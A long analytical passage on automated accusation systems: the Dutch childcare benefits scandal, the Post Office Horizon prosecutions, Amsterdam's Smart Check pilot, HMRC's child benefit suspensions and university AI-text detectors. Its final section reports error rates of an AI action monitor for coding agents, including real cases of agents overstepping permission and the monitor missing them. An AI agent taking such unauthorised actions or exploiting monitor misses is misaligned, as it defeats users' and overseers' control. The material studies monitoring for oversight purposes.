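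The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office needed to know whether foreign applicants were living in the country legally, but it could check this without treating foreigners as riskier. The authority also found that the office still held the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, years after it should have deleted them, and that staff had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. In December 2021, the authority fined the tax agency €2.75 million.

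The authority found that the model's nationality input was only "Dutch" or "not Dutch", so a Dutch citizen with a second passport counted as Dutch. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) and many other accounts state instead that the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Second nationalities were in the files that staff could search. Deleting the nationality input would therefore have fixed only part of the discrimination, because officials could still have picked out foreign names and passports themselves.

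A high score sent the file to an official, who had to work out whether something was wrong. But when Amnesty International studied the model in 2021, it found that the official received no explanation of the score. Without a specific reason to check, such as claimed hours that exceed the provider's opening times, an official can do little except ask for all the paperwork and look for a gap. The office asked parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and its letters often didn't say which document was missing.

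The tax agency came to suspect many families without using the model. After the press exposed gangs that had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, the tax agency set up a team in 2013 to pursue childcare agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat. Once the team suspected a childcare agency, it treated the agency's customers as suspects too. It assumed a precision of about 80%, meaning that about 80% of these customers were guilty, without establishing that this was true of the parents it was investigating. The tax agency stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven before it had shown that any of them had done wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised it for treating these families with disproportionate harshness.

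### One missing receipt

Carla is an invented mother whose childcare costs €12,000 a year. She receives €10,800 in benefit and must pay the other €1,200 herself. When the office checks her claim, she can prove she paid €11,700. She paid the last €300 in cash and has lost the receipt.

If the office reduced her benefit in proportion, she would keep 90% of €11,700, which is €10,530, and repay €270. But under the office's all-or-nothing rule, a parent who could not prove she had paid the full cost lost the whole year's benefit, so Carla would owe €10,800, forty times as much. A check covering three years could leave her with a debt larger than her annual income. The office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often without looking closely at what they had done, and then refused them an affordable payment plan.

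A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials about the childcare benefits program in 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed the tax agency for treating parents as members of a suspect group. It also blamed ministers, the Parliament that passed the harsh law, and the administrative courts that upheld the harshest reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021.

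The law was less rigid than the officials had said. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing rule and decided that the benefits office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved. Parliament had not changed the statute, so the rule that ruined people like Carla was an interpretation, which the benefits office had defended and the court had accepted for years. Some officials objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote that the office had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her managers set the memo aside, and Parliament did not see it until 2020.

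### What the model added

Engstrom's description of the scandal, as an automated system that wrongly accused 20,000 families, gives the automation too much of the blame. The compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and it covers benefits going back to 2005, eight years before the office had the model. Officials with a strict rule and a low opinion of claimants could do enormous damage without it. Under a proportionate rule, Carla would have owed €270 even if the officials had used the model.

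Zajko argues that people wrongly blame AI for problems in public administration, when suspicion of welfare recipients and opaque decisions are much older than AI. The Dutch inquiries largely support this. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), looked at Dutch fraud policy since the 1990s and found failures in every branch of the state.

The model still did harm. Because a check often ended in ruin, the choice of whom to check greatly affected who was ruined, and the model directed more of the checks at people without Dutch nationality. It is unclear how many of the 40,000 it selected. The model also gave officials grounds for suspicion, which they could neither examine nor refute. An AI monitor that passes a session to a human reviewer with a risk score but no explanation would put the reviewer in the same position.

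### How Horizon lost money that was never there

Horizon was an accounting system, not an enforcement system. The Post Office, which the British state owns, began installing it in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and many also kept a shop in the same building. Horizon recorded each sale of stamps, pension payment and bank deposit, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of an accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the branch's actual cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

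A shortfall can come from theft, a miscount, wrong change or an error in Horizon's figure, and the amount alone doesn't show which. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen did not clear, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts therefore showed £32,000 received and a shortfall of £24,000, although no money was missing.

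Mr Justice Fraser examined a series of such faults in *Bates v Post Office*, a case that 555 subpostmasters brought in the High Court. He ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, could change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years.

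The Post Office had long insisted that Horizon was robust because it processed millions of transactions correctly every day. It did process them correctly, but this didn't show that any particular subpostmaster's shortfall was real. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month for ten years, producing 1.2 million sets of accounts. If the software creates a serious false shortfall in only one set out of 2,000, honest subpostmasters will still face 600 false debts. An investigator needs to know what share of the serious shortfalls come from bugs, and it is almost impossible to work that out from the system's overall reliability.

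The number of convictions might have led the Post Office to ask whether Horizon was at fault. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. Most of those 90 came after Horizon was first used in 1996. The yearly rate had risen about sevenfold, but someone who already trusted Horizon could read this as good news, because the rise was equally consistent with a better system catching more thieves and a faulty one flagging innocent people. The Post Office could have told the two apart by tracing the money, because a person who steals £24,000 usually spends it or puts it somewhere.

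### Pay, sign or go to court

The subpostmasters' contract made them responsible for losses they caused through carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally treated them as responsible for any shortfall. From 2005, a subpostmaster who wanted to open a new accounting period had to pay in the missing money or accept it on screen as a debt. The screen had no option to dispute the figure, so a subpostmaster who disagreed had to accept it first and then ring a helpline. Many subpostmasters paid out of savings or borrowed from relatives. Others signed accounts showing that the cash was there and hoped the error would correct itself, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

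The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it was both the organisation that said it had lost the money and the one that investigated the suspect, controlled the evidence and decided whether to charge. Its lawyers sometimes offered to drop a theft charge if the subpostmaster admitted false accounting and repaid the shortfall. An innocent person who couldn't explain the missing money and faced prison if a jury didn't believe her had good reason to accept. People later cited these guilty pleas as a sign that Horizon's figures had been right.

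After repeatedly calling the helplines, Lee Castleton refused to pay a shortfall of about £25,000 at his branch in Bridlington. The Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court held that because he had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no way to do so. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

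The proof a subpostmaster needed was in records held by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters could print recent transactions from the branch terminal, but the printout showed only what Horizon had recorded, not whether the record was wrong. They usually lost access to the terminal if the Post Office suspended them. Fujitsu kept fuller audit data and a log of known errors. The Post Office could ask for the audit data, but its contract limited the number of requests it could make each year without paying extra, and its investigators often worked without it. In the *Bates* case, the Post Office resisted handing over the error log.

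Seema Misra's lawyers defended her without records of a known bug in Horizon. In the autumn of 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that made branches' figures disagree with the Post Office's own, and recorded in a note of the meeting that it might affect court cases. Misra went on trial that October over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon, but nobody told them about the bug. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence at her trial had not disclosed bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but did not tell the people his evidence had helped to convict.

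The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024. Hyde (2026) writes in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that at least seven people died by suicide. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, put the possible number at 13 or more.

### The computer is presumed right

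English law made the subpostmasters' position worse, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer-produced document into evidence only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. That party also had to show there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended in 1997 repealing the section without replacing it. It thought the requirement burdened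 prosecutors and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by bad input. The repeal took effect just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rests on incorrect conclusions by the Commission. Dalmellington supports the criticism, because the three false deliveries looked exactly like real ones.

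Even with the presumption, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and if the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. But the defendant has to produce some sign of a malfunction first, and the best signs are in error logs held by the prosecutor or supplier. If she asks for the logs, the prosecutor can reply that she has shown no reason to think the system was faulty. This is an unusually complete reversal of the burden of proof, because the other side holds the evidence that the accused needs to meet it.

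Even so, the presumption was not the only cause of the convictions, and perhaps not the main one. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2021, with the presumption still in force, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose. The old section 69 might not have saved Misra. Fujitsu's employees were willing to sign statements that Horizon was working properly, and a court that accepted those statements would have admitted the evidence. Requiring a signature gives little protection when the signer works for the supplier, and access to the error logs would have helped Misra far more.

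### Reform so far

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of fraud and plagiarism detectors. Reform would not cover material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, because courts deal with huge numbers of driving cases and could not hear an argument about every breathalyser.

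Distinguishing what software generates from what it records is harder than it looks. Horizon's accounts were calculated, but the fault at Dalmellington was in how a delivery was recorded. An AI monitor's output would include both kinds of evidence. Its verdict that a user was planning a crime is clearly generated. The transcript behind that verdict looks like a recording of messages, but a defendant might reasonably want to test whether it is complete.

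Campaigners then tried to change the law by amending a bill on victims and courts. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a legal charity, supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the official record of Parliament, gives a revised version from 10 March, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the minister had sent him a letter comparing other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.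 He pointed out that criminal justice still functions in those countries. This answers the concern that stricter rules are unworkable, but it doesn't show that those countries convict fewer innocent people.

Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment the same day. The minister preferred to deal with the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, and the presumption stayed in place. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New procedural rules could help by requiring prosecutors to disclose error logs or test results.

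The rules may not be able to do much more. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes them, agreed in June 2026 that they could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption also comes from the common law, so the committee might be unable to abolish it for the same reason. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly covers matters such as sentencing, reporting restrictions and the powers of court staff.

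### Why the people did not help

Officials may have deferred partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence. But even a perfectly alert official would have struggled, because officials in both programs had little evidence from outside the system. Dutch officials did not know why the model had chosen a file, and Post Office investigators could usually check a Horizon printout only against another Horizon printout.

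In the Post Office cases, the disputed software produced the main proof of a loss. The Dutch model's score, by contrast, only brought a parent under suspicion, and the office then based its case that she owed money on whatever evidence she failed to produce. In both countries, someone could have looked for independent evidence. A Dutch official could have asked the childcare centre whether the child had attended, and a Post Office investigator could have asked the cash depot how many deliveries it had sent. A reviewer of an AI monitor's flags could similarly try to open the files the agent allegedly deleted, instead of reading the monitor's summary.

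Complaints could have exposed the fault, but the institutions dealt with them one at a time. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. In the Netherlands, a tenancy dispute or a missing receipt looked like one family's problem, and judges decided each parent's appeal on its own facts, much as the Australian tribunal did with Robodebt debts. Many subpostmasters learned that they were not alone only after *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven of them in 2009.

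Organisations have a good reason to discount complaints about a system, because a thief will also say that the computer made a mistake, and an organisation that believed every such excuse would catch nobody. Even a hundred complaints don't prove that the system is faulty, but they do justify checking the complaints against the error log. This check costs much less than a trial, and it would have separated the excuses from the bugs. Somebody has to keep all the complaints in one place and have the authority to stop the accusations during the check.

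### How institutions answer a challenge

The Post Office is still defending some of its old accusations. It opposes the first appeal to reach the Court of Appeal against a conviction involving Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports an influential group's view that there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had already spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with help from the Post Office, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes criticism of its delay in reviewing those cases.

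Claimants have also had to fight for compensation. Legal costs and payments to the claimants' funders took up most of the £57.75 million settlement in the *Bates* case. At a House of Commons hearing in January 2026, a committee chair said officials had identified 611 people with a quashed conviction but had paid only 450 of them in full. Hyde calls the claims process slow and adversarial, and attributes this largely to the Post Office's own approach, not just its lawyers. In June a committee of MPs urged ministers to clear the remaining claims over unexplained shortfalls by the end of the year, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

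Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI and algorithms and sorted the responses into six kinds. Their results give some idea of how often institutions react defensively. The counts below come from their case-by-case coding, which allows several responses in one case.

| Response to the people challenging the system | Cases (of 43) |
|---|---:|
| Defended the algorithm as the right choice | 20 |
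| Withheld information | 16 |
| Denied responsibility | 15 |
| Denied or played down the harm | 15 |
| Restricted who could challenge it, or how | 9 |
| Made small concessions or delayed | 6 |

Institutions denied responsibility in 15 of the 43 cases and restricted challenges in nine. No case was coded for both, so 24 cases have one or the other. The count of nine is probably too low, because the study's text describes two more restrictions. In one, Arkansas officials argued that people who had lost hours of home care must exhaust the agency's own appeals before going to court.

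These figures can't be used to estimate how institutions usually behave. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition", and added cases from two academic studies and the news. Of the 87 candidates, they kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and they stopped collecting when new cases no longer revealed new kinds of behaviour. An agency that apologised and fixed the problem after the first telephone call would probably not be in the sample. The cases also include copyright claims and a campaign against a data centre, which have little in common with a false accusation. The sample includes the Dutch scandal but not Horizon. The researchers coded the Dutch tax agency as defending its algorithm and avoiding scrutiny, but not as denying responsibility or restricting challenges.

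Some denials of responsibility may also be justified. When a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". He had a point, since officers are supposed to treat a match as a lead. But UnitedHealth, an American insurer accused of using a faulty algorithm to refuse care, also says its tool only advises the people who decide. If the tool's owner can always blame the people who decide, while they blame the tool, the person they have wronged may find nobody who will take responsibility. A company that adds a reviewer to its AI monitor should therefore decide in advance who is responsible when both are wrong.

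The response that harmed the subpostmasters most was withholding records, and other legal cases suggest that this is a common obstacle. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. Of those, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none.

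Stewart warns that selection probably explains much of the gap between the 9% success rate without access to evidence and the 93% rate with it, because strong cases attract good lawyers, who are also better at getting documents. The coding may widen the gap further, because in borderline cases Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that tend to have better cases anyway. The group without access is also tiny, and 17 more cases without access were still going on.

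Stewart proposes that people should have a right to rerun a system with changed inputs and see whether the result changes, without having to see its code. A Dutch parent could have used this right to submit the same application with a different nationality and compare the scores. It would have helped Misra little, because Horizon's faults were intermittent and a test run when none occurred would have found nothing wrong. She needed the logs from the days when her shortfalls appeared. A user who loses an account because of an AI monitor may need both reruns and records. Rerunning the monitor on a reworded message could show that it reacts to a harmless phrase. But the company may have updated the model since, so the user would also need the original transcript and a record of which version flagged it.

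## Pilots and programs run after the scandals: Amsterdam, UK child benefit and AI-text detectors

By the early 2020s, anyone planning an automated check on the public could read about several that had gone wrong. Amsterdam's officials had the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in mind while they built Smart Check, a model for finding doubtful welfare applications. In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using travel records to suspend child benefit on a large scale. Australian Catholic University was investigating many students for suspected use of AI in 2024, a year after the Robodebt commission reported. All three organisations knew that their tools made mistakes, but they differed in whether they counted those mistakes before people were harmed.

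### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first review, hoping to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of them.

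Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which features produced a score, which the Dutch childcare officials could not do. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city trained staff to resist automation bias.

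The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city dropped age and several other variables in response, but in March 2022 the committee asked it to abandon the experiment, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A base rate that low reduces a model's precision, but caseworkers were already screening everybody, so the city also had to consider whether the model would make fewer mistakes than they did.

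The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations and could have picked up the investigators' prejudices. To check, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model, scaled in the table to 1,000 applicants in each group.

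| Original model, per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 26% | 44% |

Both groups could complain about these results. Flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, but foreign applicants who didn't need investigating were much more likely to be flagged. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one of these measures will widen it on another. The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. That share was about 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for those with Western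 ones.

The city also counted its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate a job. The caseworkers were biased too, but they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among the sound applications, it did the reverse. The gap between nationalities almost vanished, but Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the model treat full-time parents worse. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

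In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

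Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the excess flags to the training data. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably greatly overestimated how many people needed investigation. Raising the score required for a flag could have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. In an invented example, the pilot covers 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flags 100 of the men and 122 of the women. A gap that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated the sexes alike.

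Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another year of testing because the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Groot Wassink's decision was reasonable even if the bias was partly chance, because the model found problems no more reliably than caseworkers and so offered no benefit to justify the risk. But the work then went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured and never corrected. By mid-2025, the city had postponed a promised report on the subject several times.

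### Child benefit and the missing return flights

About 6.9 million UK families receive child benefit. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. A parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving money for years.

The Home Office, which runs the border, holds passenger details that airlines send before departure. It matched these against child benefit records and gave HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least twelve weeks. The details show who planned to travel, so a family that cancelled a trip could still appear to have left. The match covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC not to use this data alone to decide where anyone lived, according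 to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

HMRC tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants and found 4,183 matches to investigate. Experienced staff looked these people up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, and dropped 527 who evidently still worked in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived there. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible.

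Officials considered this a strong result, because HMRC's other child benefit checks found fraud or error in about 50% of cases. They also took it as support for suspending payments at once. Yet 1,411 families, or 39% of those who lost their payments, had been entitled to them. HMRC had expected to catch some eligible families, but it thought they would make up less than 1% of all recipients and face a "small additional administrational burden". The wrong suspensions did come to only 0.7% of the sample but, as in Ana's state, they were a large share of the people flagged.

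Before the full launch in August 2025, HMRC changed the process it had tested. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, and it thought the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. At a workshop in May, staff moved the check to the end of the process, long after payments were suspended. They also wrote a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbouring countries). The Home Office's search had grown from one year of travel to five, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. No senior official was responsible for the whole program. The cross-government board that had approved wider use after the pilot did not hear about the changes, and no rule required HMRC to report them.

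By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. An employee made each suspension by hand, so HMRC could say it used no automated decision-making. Parents had a month to prove they lived in the UK, typically with return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who lost his payments over a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, although the family had flown both ways through Heathrow. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes another family that had booked a trip to Portugal but was too ill to go. That family would have had no return ticket to send as proof.

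Calls from parents rose sharply in October, and HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of the month. It trained the temporary staff to run a simpler version of the PAYE check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other parents could confirm by telephone that they were eligible. HMRC apologised and repaid the missing benefit. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

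Published error rates differ because officials and journalists gave figures while cases were still open. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* put the rate at 63%, and GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* used a higher interim count. In a letter to Parliament that September, Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave figures for a nearly complete set of cases. Of about 23,700 closed cases, about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not, so HMRC had wrongly suspended about 61% of them. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible.

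Dropping the employment check caused fewer than half of these errors. If HMRC had run even the simplified check first, it would have spared the 5,327 people whom that check later cleared. It would still have made roughly 18,500 suspensions, about 9,100 of them affecting eligible families. Those families lost their payments because HMRC suspended them before making enquiries, as it had done in the pilot.

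The count of 14,400 could be too high or too low. HMRC thinks that confirming eligibility by telephone, without documents, made it easier to pass, so a few of those families may really have moved. But HMRC also made most of its findings of ineligibility in January and February 2026, many of them about people who had never replied. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that HMRC deemed 5,600 such people to have left the country. Silence is better evidence here than it was in Robodebt, because a family that has emigrated won't see a letter sent to its old address. It still isn't proof, and the number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered cases.

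HMRC restarted the program in March 2026. It moved the PAYE check back to the beginning and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight records. It now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four and gives parents a month to respond before it suspends payments. At first it opened 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked each one. Marks reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants. That share may rise, since eligible families' cases closed sooner in 2025. About half of the flags are still wrong, but a wrongly flagged family that responds in time keeps its payments and only has to deal with some paperwork.

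### AI-text detectors at Australian Catholic University

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added a detector for AI-written text in 2023. It estimates what percentage of an essay AI wrote and highlights the suspicious passages. A lecturer can check a plagiarism match by comparing the essay with the source, but AI-written text usually has no source to compare it with.

In April 2024, Australian Catholic University's *Introducing SAMMS* told staff that the university would not accept an AI case if a Turnitin flag was the only evidence, which was a sensible rule. The university's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* also warned staff about false positives and listed other evidence to look for. Some of it was strong, such as references to works that don't exist, but the list also included an absence of typing errors and material that was repetitive or slightly off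 topic. Careful students correct their typing errors, and students wrote repetitive essays long before AI. A lecturer who had just seen a high score could probably find something on the list in most essays.

In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for the broadcaster ABC that a university's internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any that rested on the AI detector alone. But emails and other documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

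The university also said that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI, which is hard to reconcile with the ABC's numbers. If 90% of 6,000 referrals were about AI, only about 600 were about anything else. Even if all 600 were confirmed, they would make up about half of the confirmed breaches, so there were at most about 1,200 breaches in total, or a fifth of the referrals. Either the AI share in the internal documents is too high, or more than half of all referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. In both cases, the quarter of referrals that were dismissed is a poor estimate of how many students were innocent, because it leaves out innocent students who failed to prove it.

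Proving it was difficult. Academic integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and for their internet search histories. One trainee paramedic, whose essay the detector had scored as 84% AI-written, sent in dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked to see the university's evidence, staff sent a copy of the essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript showed "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job.

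Australian Catholic University (2025) announced that it would switch off the detector from 17 March that year. Bergin reports that the university had known about problems with the detector for more than a year. The university has also stopped asking for search histories and introduced AI training for staff and students. Lecturers can still refer students whose work they find suspicious, and students were still complaining about such accusations that September.

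Other universities have had similar disputes. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, describes a hearing where a student was asked why their writing might have been flagged as AI-generated, and then told that the panel knew how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation the following week. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales, criticised universities that had relied too heavily on detectors. The ombudsman's *Casework note* says that complaints remain few, though students who accept a penalty may never complain.

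A university could easily measure a detector's false positives by running it on essays that students submitted before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because almost every flag would be a mistake. Neither Bergin's report nor the university's guidance mentions such a test.

### Who counted errors before the sanctions began

Only Amsterdam is known to have counted wrong flags while they still had no consequences. The count exposed a serious bias, but it did not predict how the corrected model would behave on live applications. The city learned that only because it counted again during the pilot.

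HMRC also had an error count before its main launch, but it got that count by suspending people's payments. Its managers tracked the number of ineligible claimants and the money saved, but not how long eligible families went without their benefit. National Audit Office staff later asked for the average and could not get one. Amsterdam's team had decided beforehand that the model must be both fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, and a named official could stop it when it was neither.

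Knowing about earlier scandals did not help Amsterdam build a fair model, but it probably made the city abandon the pilot sooner. Groot Wassink told the city council that critics would rightly have attacked him for presenting a pilot with enormous bias. HMRC officials knew the limits of travel data and designed a check to compensate, but removed it when they ran short of trained staff. A company could make the same mistake with an AI monitor if it used expert reviewers to measure the monitor's errors, then gave the flags to people who couldn't do the same checks.

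## How often AI monitors are wrong: the arithmetic and the tests

Amsterdam measured its model's errors before they harmed anyone. Anthropic has published similar measurements for auto mode, the AI monitor in Claude Code. How often a flag is correct depends on both the monitor's error rates, which look low, and how often agents attempt something dangerous, which Anthropic's tests did not measure. Independent tests on vaguer tasks produced far worse results.

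### Two stages

Auto mode's classifier checks most of the agent's actions other than reading files and editing the project's files. The actions it checks include commands to the computer, requests to websites and tasks that one agent hands to another.

For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on real oversteps when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest oversteps but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

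The second stage, in which the classifier reasons step by step, can release actions the fast filter flagged, but it never examines the actions the filter let through. Adding it can therefore only reduce false positives and increase misses. The same is true of adding human reviewers who see only flagged actions.

| Anthropic's tests, March 2026 | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
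| Harmless actions blocked, routine work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real oversteps missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% is about 40 blocked actions out of 10,000, enough for a fairly precise estimate. The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so they exclude oversteps that went unnoticed.

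In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request permits some changes, but probably not that one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. MiDAS had similar trouble judging intent.

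### A million actions

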